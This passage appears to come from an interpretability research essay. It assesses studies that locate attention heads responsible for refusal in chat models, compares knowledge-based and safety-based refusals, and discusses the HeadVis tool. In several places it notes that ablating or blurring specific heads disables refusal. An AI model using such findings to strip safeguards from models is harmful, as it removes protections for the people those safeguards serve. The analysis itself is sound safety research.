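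The projection method has another weakness in early layers. Huang and colleagues measure every head against one direction from a single layer (Yin and colleagues used layer 14 in Llama-2). A head in layer 2 writes its output much earlier in the model, where that direction may not yet represent anything related to refusal.

This account fits the published lists well. But in the example, deleting the early head's output stops refusal, while in Llama-2-7b-chat, deleting the outputs of the top-ranked heads changed almost nothing. The account therefore works only if backup heads compensate for a deleted output but not for a blurred one.

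A fairly simple experiment would show whether the two lists are connected. The experimenter would make the attention of head 2-26 uniform and measure how much heads 12-0, 12-1, 16-0 and 16-30 then write along the refusal direction on harmful requests. If they write less, the experimenter would restore their ordinary outputs while keeping 2-26's attention uniform. If refusals return, 2-26 affects refusal through the middle heads, though this would not show whether it normally supplies information they use or only disrupts them when its attention is uniform. If the middle heads write as usual and the model still complies, the studies have found separate things.

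### Refusing because of harm and refusing because of ignorance

Even if the lists did agree, the heads might not be specific to safety, because chat models also decline questions they can't answer, in much the same words. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, from September 2026, compares the two kinds of refusal using 213 sets of four closely matched prompts. In one set, the user asks for a fictional character's phone number, which the model can't know, and a neighbour's, which it shouldn't give out. In the matching harmless prompts, the user asks for the numbers of the Library of Congress and the building's management office.

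The researchers used three instruction-tuned models, from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, and a version of each that they had further trained to decline unanswerable questions and then unsafe ones. For each kind of refusal, they subtracted the average activation on the matched answerable prompts from the average on the refused ones. At the layer where the two resulting directions were most alike, their cosine similarity was between 0.70 and 0.79 in all six models.

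They also report that each direction has a projection of 0.92 to 0.95 on the line halfway between the two, which sounds like near identity. But it adds nothing to the cosine. For two vectors of length one with cosine $c$, that projection is always

$$\sqrt{\frac{1+c}{2}},$$

so a cosine of 0.75 gives 0.94, and even two perpendicular directions would give 0.71. The shared part is large, and so is the remainder.

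The researchers calculated how much each head contributes to each kind of refusal. Their formula subtracts what the head writes on the matched answerable prompt, so a head that always writes the same vector scores zero. Most heads contributed little to either kind. Most of those that contributed a lot did so to both, and a smaller group contributed to only one. This suggests that the typical refusal head contributes to refusal regardless of the reason for refusing.

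Some of that pattern comes from the method, because the two directions are similar and a head that writes along one necessarily writes partly along the other. If a head responded to both kinds of prompt with the same vector, exactly along the safety direction, its score for knowledge refusals would be about three quarters of its score for safety refusals. The result is still informative, because the head has to respond to both kinds of prompt, but the clustering would look less striking with less similar directions. The comparison of heads also used only the three further-trained versions, and training a model on both kinds of refusal in turn could lead it to use the same heads.

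Removing the ten heads most specific to "I don't know" refusals lowered the signal specific to those refusals, and in the Llama and Qwen versions the drop was larger on unanswerable prompts than on unsafe ones. Removing the shared heads had smaller and less regular effects on that signal. The researchers did not run the same test on safety-specific heads, and they measured only activations, not whether the model stopped refusing. The study therefore gives some causal evidence for heads that specialise in "I don't know" refusals, but none for heads that specialise in safety refusals, the kind that matters here.

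In the same paper, a classifier trained to tell unsafe prompts from their harmless partners also correctly classified 80% to 86% of the unanswerable prompts and their partners. A classifier trained on the unanswerable pairs was right on only 58% to 63% of the unsafe pairs, where guessing gives 50%. The signal in safety refusals evidently contains much of what is common to all refusals. Methods that derive a refusal direction from harmful and harmless prompts, such as those of Huang et al. and Chu et al., will therefore tend to rank general refusal heads near the top of their lists.

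Chu and colleagues' test with difficult mathematics and knowledge questions does not show whether the safety heads also affect refusals unrelated to safety, because models normally attempt such questions. A better test would be to mask the heads and ask about people and books that do not exist. If the model starts inventing answers, the heads serve refusal in general.

### What a head does on ordinary text

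All these studies examine heads on a narrow set of prompts. In *HeadVis* (May 2026), Luger, Kamath and colleagues present an Anthropic tool for studying what a head does across ordinary text, with four heads of Claude 3.5 Haiku as case studies. They conclude that a head's behaviour on the full range of text rarely matches what a narrow task suggests.

One of the four was an early head that previous work had described as measuring the width of a line of text. It attends from one line break to the previous one, but it also links the two parts of a long word, such as "interpret" and "ability", and the two parts of a year, attending from "776" to "1" in 1776. Its internal activations formed three separate clusters, one for each behaviour. Anyone who had tested it only on line breaks would have called it a line-width head, and ablating it would have confirmed the label.

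Another head was known for choosing the answer to multiple-choice questions, but none of the texts that activated it most contained one. Luger and colleagues think the head has one general function, which is to find the earlier text that the model is about to repeat, and that picking an answer is one case of this. They are not fully convinced, partly because they could not describe the behaviour precisely enough to test it on every example.

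A head whose ablation disables refusal might do several unrelated things, in which case ablating it would damage all of them. Or it might do one general thing that refusal also uses, such as finding the main topic of a request. In either case, refusal would depend on the head, but it would be wrong to call it a safety head.

A head's strongest examples can also mislead in the other direction, because harmful requests are rare in ordinary text. Suppose one text in a thousand contains a harmful request, and a head responds strongly to 90% of those texts and to 1% of all others. Only about 8% of its strong responses would be to harmful requests, even though it is 90 times as likely to respond to them. Luger and colleagues make a similar point about multiple-choice questions. The relevant measure is how much more often the head responds to harmful requests than to other text, which a list of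 its strongest examples doesn't show.

A third head shows a problem for any score based on attention. In a story about Zambia, it attended from the word "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to an unrelated "a" with a weight of 0.87, because an earlier head had copied information about Zambia to the position of the "a". When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight fell to 0.08. The detection score of Chu and colleagues counts only attention to the position of the harmful word. If an early head has already copied the harmful meaning to a later token, a head that reads it from there scores zero, although it detects harm just as well.

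Four heads from one model, one of them chosen because its behaviours separated so cleanly, can't show how common any of this is, and none of the four is related to refusal. They are useful here as examples of a method. In June 2026, Lin and Chanin announced in *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs* that Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of language models, had made the tool available for more than 36,000 heads in 37 models. Examining head 2-26 with it would show whether the head mostly attends to the first token of a text, as an idle head would, or gathers information from the rest of the sentence that later layers could use to recognise a harmful request.
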